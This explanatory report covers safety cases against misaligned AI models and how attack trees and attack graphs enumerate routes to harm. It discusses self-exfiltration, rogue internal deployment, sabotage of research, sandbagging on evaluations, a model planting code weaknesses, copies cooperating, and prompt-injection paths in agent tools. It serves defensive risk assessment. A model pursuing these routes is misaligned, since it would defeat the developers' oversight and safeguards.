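# Attack-path enumeration as evidence in safety cases against misaligned models

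## What is a safety case against a misaligned model, and why does it need a list of routes?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers have been working out how developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could write them to cover the possibility that their own models are misaligned. A misaligned model acts on aims that its developer did not intend and would reject. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) uses the word scheming for the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned aims. One kind of evidence for such a safety case is a list of the routes by which a misaligned model could do serious harm, with a reason why each route is unlikely to lead to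 harm.

A goods lift in a warehouse illustrates how a safety case works. The owner claims that the cabin will not fall while someone is loading it. The evidence is a load test on the ropes and a record of brake tests. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that the cabin can fall only if the ropes break or the brake slips, and since the ropes held several times the permitted load and the brake held in every test, a fall is very unlikely. Someone could accept every test result and still object that the beam above the shaft, which nobody tested, might give way. The case also holds only for its stated use, so the owner would need a new argument if the lift were to carry passengers or twice the load.

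### Why use inside the company matters most

For AI, a safety case mainly has to cover internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or run experiments. Many AI companies' safety policies instead concentrate on tests before public release, much as car makers run crash tests before a car goes on sale. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), considers this inadequate because a model can be dangerous before any customer has it.

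AI companies generally use new models internally before releasing them. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, the most advanced future systems will be used inside the companies developing them before they are used anywhere else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already works in that order. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, describes wide internal use in research, model training, security and safeguards, some of it without a human operator. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which cites the company's own report of that month.

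Anthropic (2025), in a pilot report on the earlier model Claude Opus 4, expected a substantial fraction of the total catastrophic risk to come through this internal use. Anthropic's own staff are the first to give models many of their most powerful permissions. Models used internally can also gain access to large amounts of computing power and encounter situations that affect their own survival. Sabotage there would also have the greatest effect on the later course of AI, because the model helps with the safety research and code on which its successors depend. Outsiders see little of this use, and the 2026 paper *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes external oversight of it as limited. The paper concludes that developers themselves must supply evidence that the models they use internally are safe.

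Three kinds of harm recur in this setting. One is research sabotage, in which a model deliberately spoils research work that the developer gives it. The model can sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability, through many small lapses such as buggy code, wasted experiments and false conclusions. It can also make a few well-chosen changes that reverse an important result.

Escalation of access means that a model uses its permissions to obtain others that nobody gave it. This can lead to a rogue internal deployment, which is a copy of the model running on its developer's own computers without the usual safeguards. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests that such a deployment is probably harder to prevent than theft of the model but easier to end, since the developer knows where its own computers are.

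Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to computers outside its developer's control. The developer's monitoring does not cover the copy, and whoever runs the copy can retrain it to remove any safety training.

These events are earlier steps that would make a catastrophe more likely or harder to stop. Focusing on them is practical because, according to the Redwood essay, a model not wildly more capable than people would probably need a great many actions to cause a catastrophe, and each action gives working safeguards a chance to catch it. After a rogue deployment, those chances are mostly gone.

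### Why general evidence is not enough

A developer would not need a list of routes if it could show that a model has no dangerous aims, or that the model is too weak to carry out a harmful plan. Either conclusion would hold for every route, including those nobody had thought of. Balesni and colleagues call the second argument an inability argument. In 2024 they found that developers relied primarily on it, and they expected it to become harder to make as models improved, which it has. In 2025 Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026 it described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, if not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours.

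The argument from good aims has a different gap. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, but that it might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. This is reassuring about plans that need weeks of consistent effort, but less so about harm that a single action could cause. Anthropic therefore judged its general evidence significant but not sufficient on its own, and examined nine routes one at a time.

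Assessing safeguards also requires a list of routes, because how well they would contain a model depends on what it might try to do. A limit on outgoing network traffic is relevant to self-exfiltration but not to a false conclusion in a research memo.

### From the list to a low total

Stripped down, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

- Each route on the list carries little risk.
- The list covers all, or nearly all, of the risk in question.
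- So the total risk is low.

The second premise, the coverage claim, is that the list of routes is complete. No amount of evidence about the individual routes supports it.

The limit we can put on total risk depends on how much of the risk the list covers. Suppose, for illustration, that a list has nine routes, and the chance of catastrophe through each is at most 1 in 10,000. The chance of catastrophe through any of them is then at most the sum, 9 in 10,000. Even if the list is complete, low risks on each route can add up to a high total when there are many routes. If the list is incomplete, the total also depends on the share of risk it misses. For the same nine routes with the same limits, the total is at most 10 in 10,000 if they carry nine tenths of all the risk, 18 in 10,000 if they carry half, and 90 in 10,000 if they carry a tenth.

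Coverage can also get worse while the list stays the same. Suppose the listed routes carry a risk of 9 in 10,000 and the unlisted risk is 1 in 10,000. If better safeguards cut the listed risk tenfold, to 0.9 in 10,000, the total falls from 10 to 1.9 in 10,000, but more than half of the remaining risk is now unlisted. Further work on the listed routes can't bring the total below 1 in 10,000.

In practice, developers do not put figures like these on their routes. Anthropic wrote in its pilot report that it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability, and it stated the coverage claim in words instead. It called the listed routes "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. It expected the overwhelming majority of the relevant risk to pass through these routes or through similar outcomes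 that the same countermeasures would address. Including similar outcomes makes the claim easier to believe but harder to test, because someone has to judge what counts as similar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this premise, "Threat modeling is sufficient", as a numbered claim separate from the assessments of single pathways.

How to support such a claim is an open problem. Balesni and colleagues recommend devoting substantial resources to threat modelling, involving a diverse set of experts and updating the threat model as research comes in, but they note that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that it is complete. Whether a lift's beam fails does not depend on what the owner tested, but a scheming model, if there were one, might choose its route, and it would have reason to prefer one that its developer had overlooked. An omission that would be tolerable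 in a list of accidents may therefore be much more serious in a list of things an adversary could do.

### Pathways and attack paths

A list of routes can be broad or detailed, which affects what "complete" means. A pathway is a broad category of route to harm, such as self-exfiltration, that a developer names in a risk report. An attack path is one specific chain of steps from a starting position to a goal, within a model of a particular system. For a house, "entry through the ground floor" would be a pathway, while climbing the back fence, getting in through the unlocked kitchen window and going along the hall to the study would be an attack path.

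A handful of pathways can cover a vast number of attack paths. It is fairly easy to believe that a list of pathways is complete, since a broad enough category includes almost anything, but the verdict on each pathway is harder to defend. For example, someone who says a burglar is unlikely to enter a house through the ground floor is making a judgement about every door and window on that floor, including any that the owner has forgotten. An analyst can check a single attack path step by step and say exactly which lock would stop it, but locking the kitchen window does not make the rest of the ground floor more secure.

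### Would the model try, and would it succeed?

Two questions arise about every route, whatever its size. Would the model attempt it? And if it did, would the attempt succeed? The answer to the first is the model's propensity. The answer to the second depends on the model's abilities and on the safeguards around it. Balesni and colleagues build the distinction into a formula for the risk from scheming over a model's whole life:

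P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will)

The three factors are multiplied together, so if a developer can show that any one of them is close to zero, the product is too. The formula is meant to organise the reasoning. Its authors thought that probabilities produced by current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

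The safety argument depends on different factors for different routes. Anthropic graded each route by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. Self-exfiltration followed by independent operation would take few but difficult actions, and Anthropic rated its monitoring and related safeguards as a strong reason for confidence. Leaking confidential documents would take few actions and hardly any skill, so Anthropic rated the safeguards as weak and rested much of its argument on the model not being inclined to do it. Anthropic said it was least able to rule out this route, but that it was also the furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

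Anthropic counted lack of propensity as a moderate or strong reason for confidence for all nine pathways, while it rated safeguards as weak for three. It relied on arguments about a model's aims a good deal more than Balesni and colleagues had advised the year before. They had considered the science behind such arguments too immature for a safety case to rely mainly on them, and had given them a supporting role.

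The two questions are also less separate than the formula implies. Much of the evidence that an attempt would fail comes from tests of what the model can do, and a model inclined to attempt sabotage might also sandbag those tests. Reassuring results would then be least reliable when the model is misaligned, which is the situation the safety case is about. Anthropic thought sandbagging very unlikely for Opus 4, partly because it had trained the model hard for better performance, and partly because the model would have had to recognize that it was being tested without showing this in its written reasoning.

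### Where these arguments came from

Safety cases were in use long before they were applied to AI. A turning point in Britain was the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation be required to submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations requiring this followed in 1992. Responsibility for arguing that an installation was safe moved to the company that ran it and knew its hazards best.

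AI researchers took up safety cases in earnest in 2024. Clymer and colleagues published a general proposal that year, and Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Balesni and colleagues, from Apollo Research, the UK AI Safety Institute, Redwood Research and elsewhere, drew on both papers the same year to apply safety cases to scheming. They acknowledged that nobody could yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions their arguments needed. Their paper also contains an early list of routes, which they called non-exhaustive. Its seven scenarios include deceiving evaluators, poisoning a successor's training data, sabotaging safety research, swaying voters or executives, and developing a pathogen.

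On 28 October 2025, Anthropic published the first report by a developer on a model already in use, a pilot on Opus 4. The company's safety policy had promised an "affirmative case" about misalignment once its models passed a certain level of capability. Opus 4 had not reached that level, so the report was practice. In the accompanying announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained that they called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had met a risk level fixed in advance, whereas they were describing the risk as they found it. They knew of no comparable document from any other leading developer. A month later, the lead author still used the term "safety case" in a talk titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The report took six months and drew on information from hundreds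 of people.

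## How do attack trees and attack graphs list the routes to a goal?

Anthropic described its nine pathways in words and judged them one at a time. Computer security has more systematic ways to list the routes to a harmful goal. An attack tree starts from the goal and repeatedly splits it into smaller sub-goals. An attack graph works forward from what the attacker has at the start, one action at a time. People mostly draw trees by hand, but programs can generate graphs from a description of the system.

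### Opening a safe

Attack trees owe their name to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, although engineers had long drawn similar "fault trees" to trace how a machine might break down. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained the method with a thief who wants to open a safe. The thief can cut the safe open, pick the lock, arrange for a faulty installation or learn the combination, and there are several ways to learn it:

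- Open the safe (OR): $10,000
  - Cut it open: $10,000
  - Pick the lock: $30,000
  - Get the installer to fit it badly: $100,000
  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR): $20,000
      - Bribe them: $20,000
      - Threaten them: $60,000
      - Blackmail them: $100,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): $60,000
        - Listen to a conversation: $20,000
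        - Get someone to say the combination in it: $40,000

Schneier made up the costs for illustration. His patent on the method, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), lists them all. The tree above follows the article, which gives $60,000 for threats and $20,000 for bribery, while the patent swaps these two figures.

The entries with nothing beneath them are leaves, which represent the attacker's actions. An analyst estimates a cost for each leaf, and all the other costs follow from two rules. The attacker needs only one branch of an OR node, so the node costs as much as its cheapest branch. An AND node requires every branch, so it costs their sum. Eavesdropping is the only AND node here, and it costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. Getting the combination from someone who knows it is an OR node, so it costs $20,000, the least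 of $20,000, $60,000, $100,000 and $60,000. Applying the OR rule twice more gives $10,000 at the top, which is the cost of cutting the safe open.

Changing a leaf and recalculating shows how much a safeguard is worth. Suppose the owner buys a safe that nobody can cut. The cheapest attack is now bribery, at $20,000. If the owner also pays the people who know the combination enough that bribing one of them costs $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes picking the lock, at $30,000.

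The answer also depends on the attacker. Cutting, lock-picking and listening in all need special equipment, so a thief without any would have chosen bribery from the start. Schneier calculates that the pay rise raises the cost of this thief's cheapest attack from $20,000 to $60,000, the cost of threats. It makes no difference to a thief who has cutting gear and faces the original safe.

Leaves can carry other values, which combine by other rules. If they carry the level of skill each action requires, an AND node takes the highest level among its branches, since the attacker has to manage the hardest step. Probabilities are harder to combine because they depend on how the attacker chooses. Schneier's patent labels one version of the tree with the chance that each attack succeeds and another with the chance that the attacker attempts it. Cutting succeeds 80% of the time and lock-picking 70%,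 but the attacker attempts each only 30% of the time. If we multiply the two chances for every attack and add the results, this attacker gets into the safe about 53% of the time. An attacker who knew the success rates would always cut, and would get in 80% of the time. One who could try all eight attacks in turn, with independent chances of success, would get in about 98% of the time. The patent's rule of adding probabilities at an OR node works only where the attacker makes a single attempt, since 80% and 70% would otherwise add up to 150%.

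Drawing a tree can also show that people are worrying about the wrong thing. Schneier drew one for reading an email encrypted with PGP, a popular encryption program. Users tended to worry about whether their keys were long enough, but breaking the encryption is only one of many branches in the tree, and it's much harder than others, such as recording what the user types. The PGP tree can also serve as a single branch of a larger tree for reading messages on a particular computer. Whoever builds the larger tree needs only the value at the top of the smaller one, so specialists can work on separate parts.

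### A tree as a set of attacks

Schneier did not say exactly what a tree means, and Mantel and Probst (2019) recall that researchers criticised the resulting ambiguity. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, removed it. For them, an attack is a collection of leaf actions that together reach the goal, and a tree stands for the set of all its attacks. Writing A(n) for the attacks at node n, they define the set from the bottom up:

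- For a leaf a, A(a) contains one attack, {a}.
- For an OR node with branches m and k, A(n) contains every attack in A(m) and every attack in A(k).
- For an AND node with branches m and k, A(n) contains every combination of one attack from A(m) with one attack from A(k).

One of their examples has three ways to enter a building illegally: {steal key, open door}, {force lock, open door} and {pick lock, open door}. Schneier's attack tree for opening a safe has nine leaves and eight attacks. Seven of the attacks take a single action, and the eighth combines the two actions needed for eavesdropping.

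A reviewer can use this definition to check whether two trees disagree. Two analysts may group the same actions under different headings and draw trees that look different, but if both trees yield the same set of attacks, the analysts differ only in how they arranged the actions. The definition leaves out the order of the actions, which often matters. For example, a burglar has to open a window before climbing through it. Mantel and Probst list later variants of the method, including one with a version of AND that specifies the order.

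A minimal attack set is a set of actions that achieves the attacker's goal but would fail if any action were left out. For example, {steal key, open door} is minimal, but {steal key, pick lock, open door} is not, because an attacker with the key doesn't need to pick the lock. An analyst only needs to list the minimal sets, because every other successful set contains one of them. Commercial software can produce these lists. Amenaza's *Acme Attack Scenarios* shows part of one for an imaginary company's web store.

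Calculating costs node by node gives the same answer as listing every attack and pricing each one. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that this holds whenever the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. For costs, this means that

x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

Adding the cost of x to the cheaper of y and z gives the same total as pricing x with y and x with z separately and choosing the cheaper combination.

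The node-by-node method can go wrong when one action serves two purposes. *Analysis of Attack Trees* (Kuipers, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who needs to know how to use a secured system and how to get into it. Hiring an expert helps with both. Suppose the expert charges $10,000, plus $5,000 for obtaining the access code, and every alternative costs more. Working up the tree gives $10,000 for the knowledge and $15,000 for the way in, a total of $25,000. But the attacker hires the expert only once, so the true cost is $15,000. An analyst who missed this would think the system safer than it is. Kuipers handles shared actions by converting the tree into a binary decision diagram, a compact form of a true-or-false formula in which each action appears as one variable.

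Some trees include the defender's moves. The diagram *How to open a locked door?* shows a reinforced door as a defence against brute force. Schneier's patent allows for alternating layers, with a countermeasure beneath an attack, an attack on that countermeasure beneath it, and so on. This layering makes it harder to count a safeguard as effective without asking how an attacker would deal with it.

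### From trees to attack graphs

An attack tree works well for a safe, which the thief either opens or doesn't, but in a computer network each success changes what the attacker can do next. In *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, Ammann, Pamula and colleagues describe a typical break-in as a chain of exploits, actions that each take advantage of a weakness and set up the next. These chains can split, rejoin and pass through the same machine on the way to different goals.

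To build an attack graph, an analyst describes every available action by its preconditions and its effects. The preconditions are facts that have to hold before the attacker can take the action, and the effects are facts that hold afterwards. Oleg Sheyner and four colleagues worked through a small case in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprinted. An intruder on the internet wants to disrupt a database on one of two computers behind a firewall, and needs administrative control of that computer. The intruder can

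- use a flaw in a file-transfer service to make a computer trust an outside machine;
- log in from a trusted machine without a password, as an ordinary user;
- use a second flaw to turn an ordinary user's access into administrative control.

Each action has an effect that the next one needs, so together they form an attack path. A fourth action gives administrative control in a single step. In Sheyner's graph, each node is a state of the whole network, including the intruder's access on each computer, and each edge is an action that changes one state into another.

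Before such tools existed, red teams, specialists who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, drew attack graphs by hand. Jha, Sheyner and Wing call this tedious and error-prone in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, and Sheyner's 2002 paper describes it as impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Jha, who worked on both papers, values red teams but points out that they cannot guarantee that they have explored every possibility (*Model Checking and Security*, 2008). By then, programs already did some of the work. Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* presented an early system from Sandia National Laboratories that picked out the paths that were most likely to succeed or took the least effort.

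### Generating every path by model checking

Sheyner and his colleagues used model checking, a technique for verifying that a design always has a required property. A model checker takes a formal description of a system and searches the states the system can reach. If the property can fail, the checker normally outputs one sequence of steps that makes it fail. Sheyner and his colleagues checked the property that the intruder never gains administrative control of the database computer without setting off an alarm. A sequence that breaks this property is an attack path that sets off no alarm.

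One path was not enough for their purpose, so they modified the program to return all of them in a single graph. Their method has three steps:

1. Find every state that the attacker can reach from the start.
2. Keep only the states from which the attacker can go on to reach the goal.
3. Keep only the actions that lead from one of these states to another.

They proved that the resulting graph is "exhaustive", meaning that it contains every successful attack in the model, and "succinct", meaning that it contains no dead ends. An exhaustive graph gives an analyst more than a long list from a red team does, because any path missing from the graph is impossible in the system model. This assurance doesn't cover actions or connections left out of the model.

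The drawback is the number of states. A system described by 30 true-or-false facts has up to 2^30 states, more than a billion, and every further fact doubles that number. Symbolic model checkers store large sets of states in compressed form, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Assuming that attackers keep what they gain

In 2002, Paul Ammann, Duminda Wijesekera and Saket Kaushik proposed a simplifying assumption, called monotonicity, that an attacker never loses a privilege once they have gained it. If it holds, taking one action never prevents another, so the analysis does not need to follow different orders of events separately. It can start from the initial facts, take every action whose preconditions hold, add the effects to the list of facts and repeat until nothing new appears.

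With 30 facts, this process ends after at most 30 rounds, because every round but the last must add at least one fact. If there are 100 possible actions, the program makes at most 3,000 checks, compared with about a billion possible states before. The work still grows with the size of the network, but it no longer doubles with each added fact.

Real attackers sometimes lose access. An exploit may crash the service that the next step needs, or an administrator may notice something odd and reset a password. An analysis that ignores such losses will usually err by including paths that would fail in practice. In a safety argument, this is much better than leaving out paths that would work. However, the analysis doesn't account for defenders who respond quickly, and people may have to spend time ruling out paths that were never feasible.

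MulVAL, a program that Ou (2005) presented in a doctoral thesis, takes this approach using logic. Its input is a list of facts about the network and a fairly small set of general rules in Datalog, a language for logical deduction. For example, one rule might be that if a computer runs a program with a known flaw, and the attacker can reach that program over the network, then the attacker can run code on the computer. An off-the-shelf logic engine applies the rules until no new facts follow.

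The attack graph comes from the engine's record of which rules led to which facts. Each node is a single fact or a rule connecting facts, so the graph doesn't require a node for every state of the whole network. It also has the logic of an attack tree. A rule works like an AND node because all its conditions must hold, and a fact works like an OR node because any rule that produces it is enough. The graph differs from an attack tree in that a program draws it and many branches can share the same fact.

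In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen compared their method with Sheyner's tool and found that the tool ran into exponential growth on networks of moderate size. Their own graphs grow polynomially, so doubling the network might make the graph four or eight times as large, but adding one machine does not double it. They used one ordinary desktop computer of the time to generate graphs for networks of 1,000 machines in which every machine could connect to every other.

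### Why programs compute paths instead of writing them out

A small graph can contain an enormous number of paths. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and the attacker has five possible actions at each. There are 50 actions in all, and someone could draw the graph on a sheet of paper. The number of paths is 5 multiplied by itself ten times:

5^10 = 9,765,625

Reading all the paths at one per second, without a break, would take 113 days. Adding a sixth action at each stage would increase the number of actions in the graph from 50 to 60 and the number of paths to 60,466,176.

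An analyst rarely needs to see all of these. To find the cheapest path, a program can pick the cheapest action at each stage, looking at 50 costs in total. When the options at one stage depend on earlier choices, it can instead work through the graph, recording the lowest cost of reaching each state. Either way, it takes every path into account but writes down only the one it returns. An attack tree is compact because it also represents attacks without listing each one. An AND node with ten OR nodes beneath it, each with five leaves, has 50 leaves and stands for 9,765,625 attacks.

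The number of paths is a poor measure of danger. A ten-stage attack with two minor variants at each stage has 1,024 paths, but a single safeguard might stop all of them. The count also changes when the analyst describes the same system in more detail. It makes more sense to ask whether any path reaches the goal, how hard the easiest one is, and what the paths have in common.

### Blocking many paths at once

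A cut set is a set of actions or connections whose removal leaves the attacker with no path to the goal. (Fault-tree specialists, and Amenaza, use the same term for a minimal attack set, which is nearly the opposite.) A choke point is a single step that many or all paths share. All three ways into Mauw and Oostdijk's building involve opening the door, so an extra bolt holding it shut would stop all three. The eight attacks on Schneier's safe have no action in common, and the owner would have to block at least one action in each.

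In the ten-stage example, the effect of removing five actions depends on which ones the defender chooses. Removing all five actions at one stage leaves no paths, while removing one action from each of five stages leaves 4^5 × 5^5 = 3,200,000. The second choice eliminates more than six million paths, which might look impressive in a report, but the attacker can still reach the goal.

Anyone can check a proposed cut set by removing its actions from the attack model and running the analysis again. If the goal is then unreachable, every path in the model is closed, including those nobody has examined. This is a stronger result than assessing paths one at a time would give, but it holds only if the safeguards prevent those actions. A safeguard that only makes an action less likely lowers the risk but leaves the path open.

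Finding the smallest or cheapest cut set is harder than checking one. Mauw and Oostdijk use the cost of defence as an example of a value that doesn't fit their rules for trees. Suppose it costs $500 to bolt the building's door, $300 to protect the key, $400 to stop anyone forcing the lock and $200 to stop anyone picking it. Choosing the cheapest defence against each of the three attacks separately costs $900 in total, but the bolt stops all three for $500. Considering each attack separately misses this saving because one safeguard can stop several attacks.

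Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, treat the general problem as choosing the fewest measures that together affect every attack. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. They therefore use standard algorithms that find a good solution without guaranteeing the best. A cut set that is larger than necessary requires more measures from the defender but blocks the paths just as well, so finding the smallest one matters less for a safety argument.

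### Permission graphs in company networks

Many attack paths in company networks involve no software flaw, only permissions that each work as intended but combine in ways nobody planned. For example, a help-desk employee may belong to a group that can administer office laptops, and a senior administrator may have logged in to one of those laptops. Anyone who takes over the employee's account can then control the laptop, and may be able to take over the administrator's account from there.

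A permission graph shows such combinations. Its nodes are accounts, groups and computers, and its edges are relations such as "belongs to", "can administer" and "has logged in to". BloodHound, a well-known tool that Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released in 2016, draws these graphs for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Attackers and defenders both use it. Its input comes from the company's own directory, so users don't have to guess who belongs to which group.

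Security firms call the ongoing use of such graphs attack path management. A team decides which accounts and computers matter most, computes the paths leading to them, looks for choke points and removes the permissions that the most paths depend on. Removing one group's right to administer a server may close thousands of paths at once, while retraining one careless user may close only those that start from that user's account. The team then repeats the analysis, because permissions change whenever someone joins, changes jobs or needs temporary access.

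### What people have to supply

All these methods combine information about a system with a person's judgement of what an attacker could do in it. They differ in how much of the work a program can do.

| Method | Input | What a program can work out | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | A goal, its sub-goals and a value for each leaf | The other values, the cheapest attack and the set of attacks | The tree itself and the leaf values |
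| Graph from model checking | A system model, actions with preconditions and effects, and a property to test | Every state and action on a route to the goal | The actions, the property and the level of detail |
| Graph from logical rules | Network data and general attack rules | Every fact the attacker can bring about, and how | The rules and the goal |
| Permission graph | Accounts, groups, permissions and logins | Paths between any two accounts or computers | Which permissions give control, and what most needs protecting |

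People do nearly all the work of building an attack tree. Schneier advises listing all the attacks one can think of, passing the tree to someone else to add more, and repeating this, possibly over several months. The leaf values also need research. To find out whether thieves might find a safe's combination written down, his patent suggests reading the company's rules for handling the safe and interviewing staff, because they may break the rules and keep the combination in a desk drawer.

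Network tools can collect much of their input automatically from vulnerability scanners, machine inventories and firewall settings. But scanners miss things, and according to a book chapter from InformIT, one network tool, Topological Vulnerability Analysis, can find every attack path only if its scans are complete. Specialists supply the rules about what attackers can do, and they may not know every technique. The person building the model also chooses how much detail to include. If the model records only which computers can connect, a stolen password doesn't change the result, even if an intruder could use it.

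A person also has to supply the goal, in a form that a program can test. "The intruder has administrative control of the database computer" is either true or false in every state of Sheyner's model. The model does not record whether the company suffers serious harm, so someone first has to decide which states would count as serious harm. If that person leaves one out, the program will not look for paths to it.

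## Have these methods been applied to AI systems, and to a model as the attacker?

Researchers have used attack graphs and attack trees on AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a web browser or an email account. The attacker in these examples is usually an outsider who tricks the agent. Some researchers treat the model itself as the attacker, but they mostly use other methods, and their published work doesn't map a real developer's systems.

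### Attack graphs for teams of agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, the program that derives attack graphs from facts and logical rules. It adds facts about which agent receives the user's request, which agents pass data to each other, which can reach the internet, and which language model each one runs on.

Gandhi and colleagues also needed a list of known weaknesses. Network tools can look up software flaws in public databases, but language models had no standard equivalent, so the researchers started one. It held 44 records covering 37 versions of language models, drawn from three papers and their own experiments. They included attack success rates where a source reported them.

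One of ATAG's rules covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. Under this rule, an agent is vulnerable if it receives the user's input, runs on a model with a known prompt-injection weakness, and has no filter on incoming text. Other rules cover the agents that receive its output. ATAG lists the attack paths in the resulting graph and ranks them by risk. It calculates the risk of a step by multiplying the risks of all the conditions the step requires. When several steps lead to the same result, it uses the highest risk among them.

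Gandhi and colleagues tried this on two small applications, a trip planner with three agents in a row and an email responder with five agents. The trip planner's graph contained a chain from a planted instruction to a misleading itinerary. The email responder's graph led to two harmful outcomes, leaking the agents' instructions and leaking the user's mail. The graphs captured every attack the researchers had demonstrated, but the researchers had written the rules, three for the trip planner and six for the email responder, with those attacks in mind. The result shows that MulVAL can express attacks on agents, but it is little evidence that ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of. The researchers left larger applications to future work.

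Multiplying the risks is also questionable, because it treats the steps as independent. Every agent in both applications ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so a trick that works on one agent may well work on the next. If three steps each succeed half the time, the whole chain succeeds 12.5% of the time when the steps are independent, but 50% of the time when they always succeed or fail together.

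### Attack trees for a personal assistant

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, start from the harm. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system and where it crosses between trusted and untrusted parts. The system's owner then rates how bad it would be if each asset were leaked, altered or unavailable. Each serious outcome becomes an "impact scenario" at the top of an attack tree, which the analyst builds in three stages:

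1. Split the scenario into objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve.
2. Choose techniques for each objective from public catalogues, such as those of the software security foundation OWASP and the research organisation MITRE.
3. Match each technique to the specific places in the system where an attacker could use it.

The analyst rates the likelihood of success at each place as low, moderate or high, given the attacker's skill and the existing safeguards. An objective takes the rating of its easiest route, and the scenario takes the rating of its hardest objective. Combining the scenario's rating with the severity of the harm gives a risk score from 1 to 9.

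Van hamme and colleagues tested the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in an imagined deployment by a developer who runs an online booking service alone. They found nine impact scenarios and rated the harm as high in eight. In one, a malicious customer writes to the support mailbox to obtain other customers' records. The risk was 9 with the default settings and did not change when they put the assistant's commands in a sandbox with no network access, because the assistant had other connections to the outside. It fell to 3 when they added two further controls on those connections.

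Because the score counts only the easiest route, it can hide many moderately likely ones. If "moderate" meant a 30% chance of success, five independent moderate routes would give the attacker an 83% chance that at least one works, but the objective would still be rated moderate. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise looking at all feasible routes as well. They also note that a tree can be only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues, although its structure makes it easy to see which scenarios a newly discovered technique affects.

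In another of their scenarios, there is no attacker, and the assistant misinterprets a routine request and corrupts the booking records. The risk is 6, or 3 if the assistant can only read the database. This is closer to the case of a misaligned model because the harm begins with the model. But a misaligned model might also look for the weakest safeguard, which an assistant that misinterprets a request doesn't do.

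### The model as target and the model as attacker

Both ATAG and the adversarial scenarios in MATRA model an outsider who exploits an agent. The example graph in *SoK* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI agents, also starts with content that an attacker controls. By contrast, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a misaligned model as an "agentic insider threat", which arises from training and requires no external adversary.

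Much of the top of an attack tree could stay the same when the attacker is a model rather than a person. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats rogue employees and rogue models as two sources of the same harms, such as stolen weights or corrupted safety research. The analysis changes a good deal lower in the tree.

The early steps of an attack graph often describe how an outsider gets into a system, but a model deployed internally already has the permissions its developer gave it for its work. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind expect such a model to depend less than a human intruder on exploring the network and gaining further access, because some copy of it may already have the access it needs. The model may also write code for the systems around it, and could introduce a weakness to use later. An attack graph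 computed from the current configuration would omit that weakness unless the analyst had listed changing the code among the available actions.

Harmful work also uses the same actions as ordinary work. A developer can't forbid a research model to write code, run experiments and report results, even though it could use these actions to sabotage the research. A permission graph would show the same edge for an honest report and a misleading one, so removing that edge would block both. The analyst could treat them as separate actions, but would then have to estimate how often a reviewer can tell them apart. Phuong and colleagues conclude that developers must detect harmful intent from context as well as restrict access.

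A misaligned model can also act through many copies. Malicious insiders normally make up less than 0.1% of a company's staff, by the figure Phuong and colleagues use, but a misaligned model could be behind nearly all of a company's agents. Suppose a goal requires three permissions and three copies of the model each have a different one. An analyst who examines each copy separately will find no path to the goal, but one who treats them as a single attacker with all three permissions may find one. Phuong and colleagues take the second, more cautious approach, assuming that all copies share an aim and cooperate. Some of the resulting paths may not be feasible, because the copies would need to communicate and each might lose its memory when its task ends, whereas attack graphs usually assume that attackers keep what they gain.

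Having many copies can weaken safeguards too. A rule that two people must approve a sensitive action works because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that AI agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, so one agent's approval of another's work is a weaker check. An attack tree that counted the two agents as independent obstacles would overstate the difficulty of the attack.

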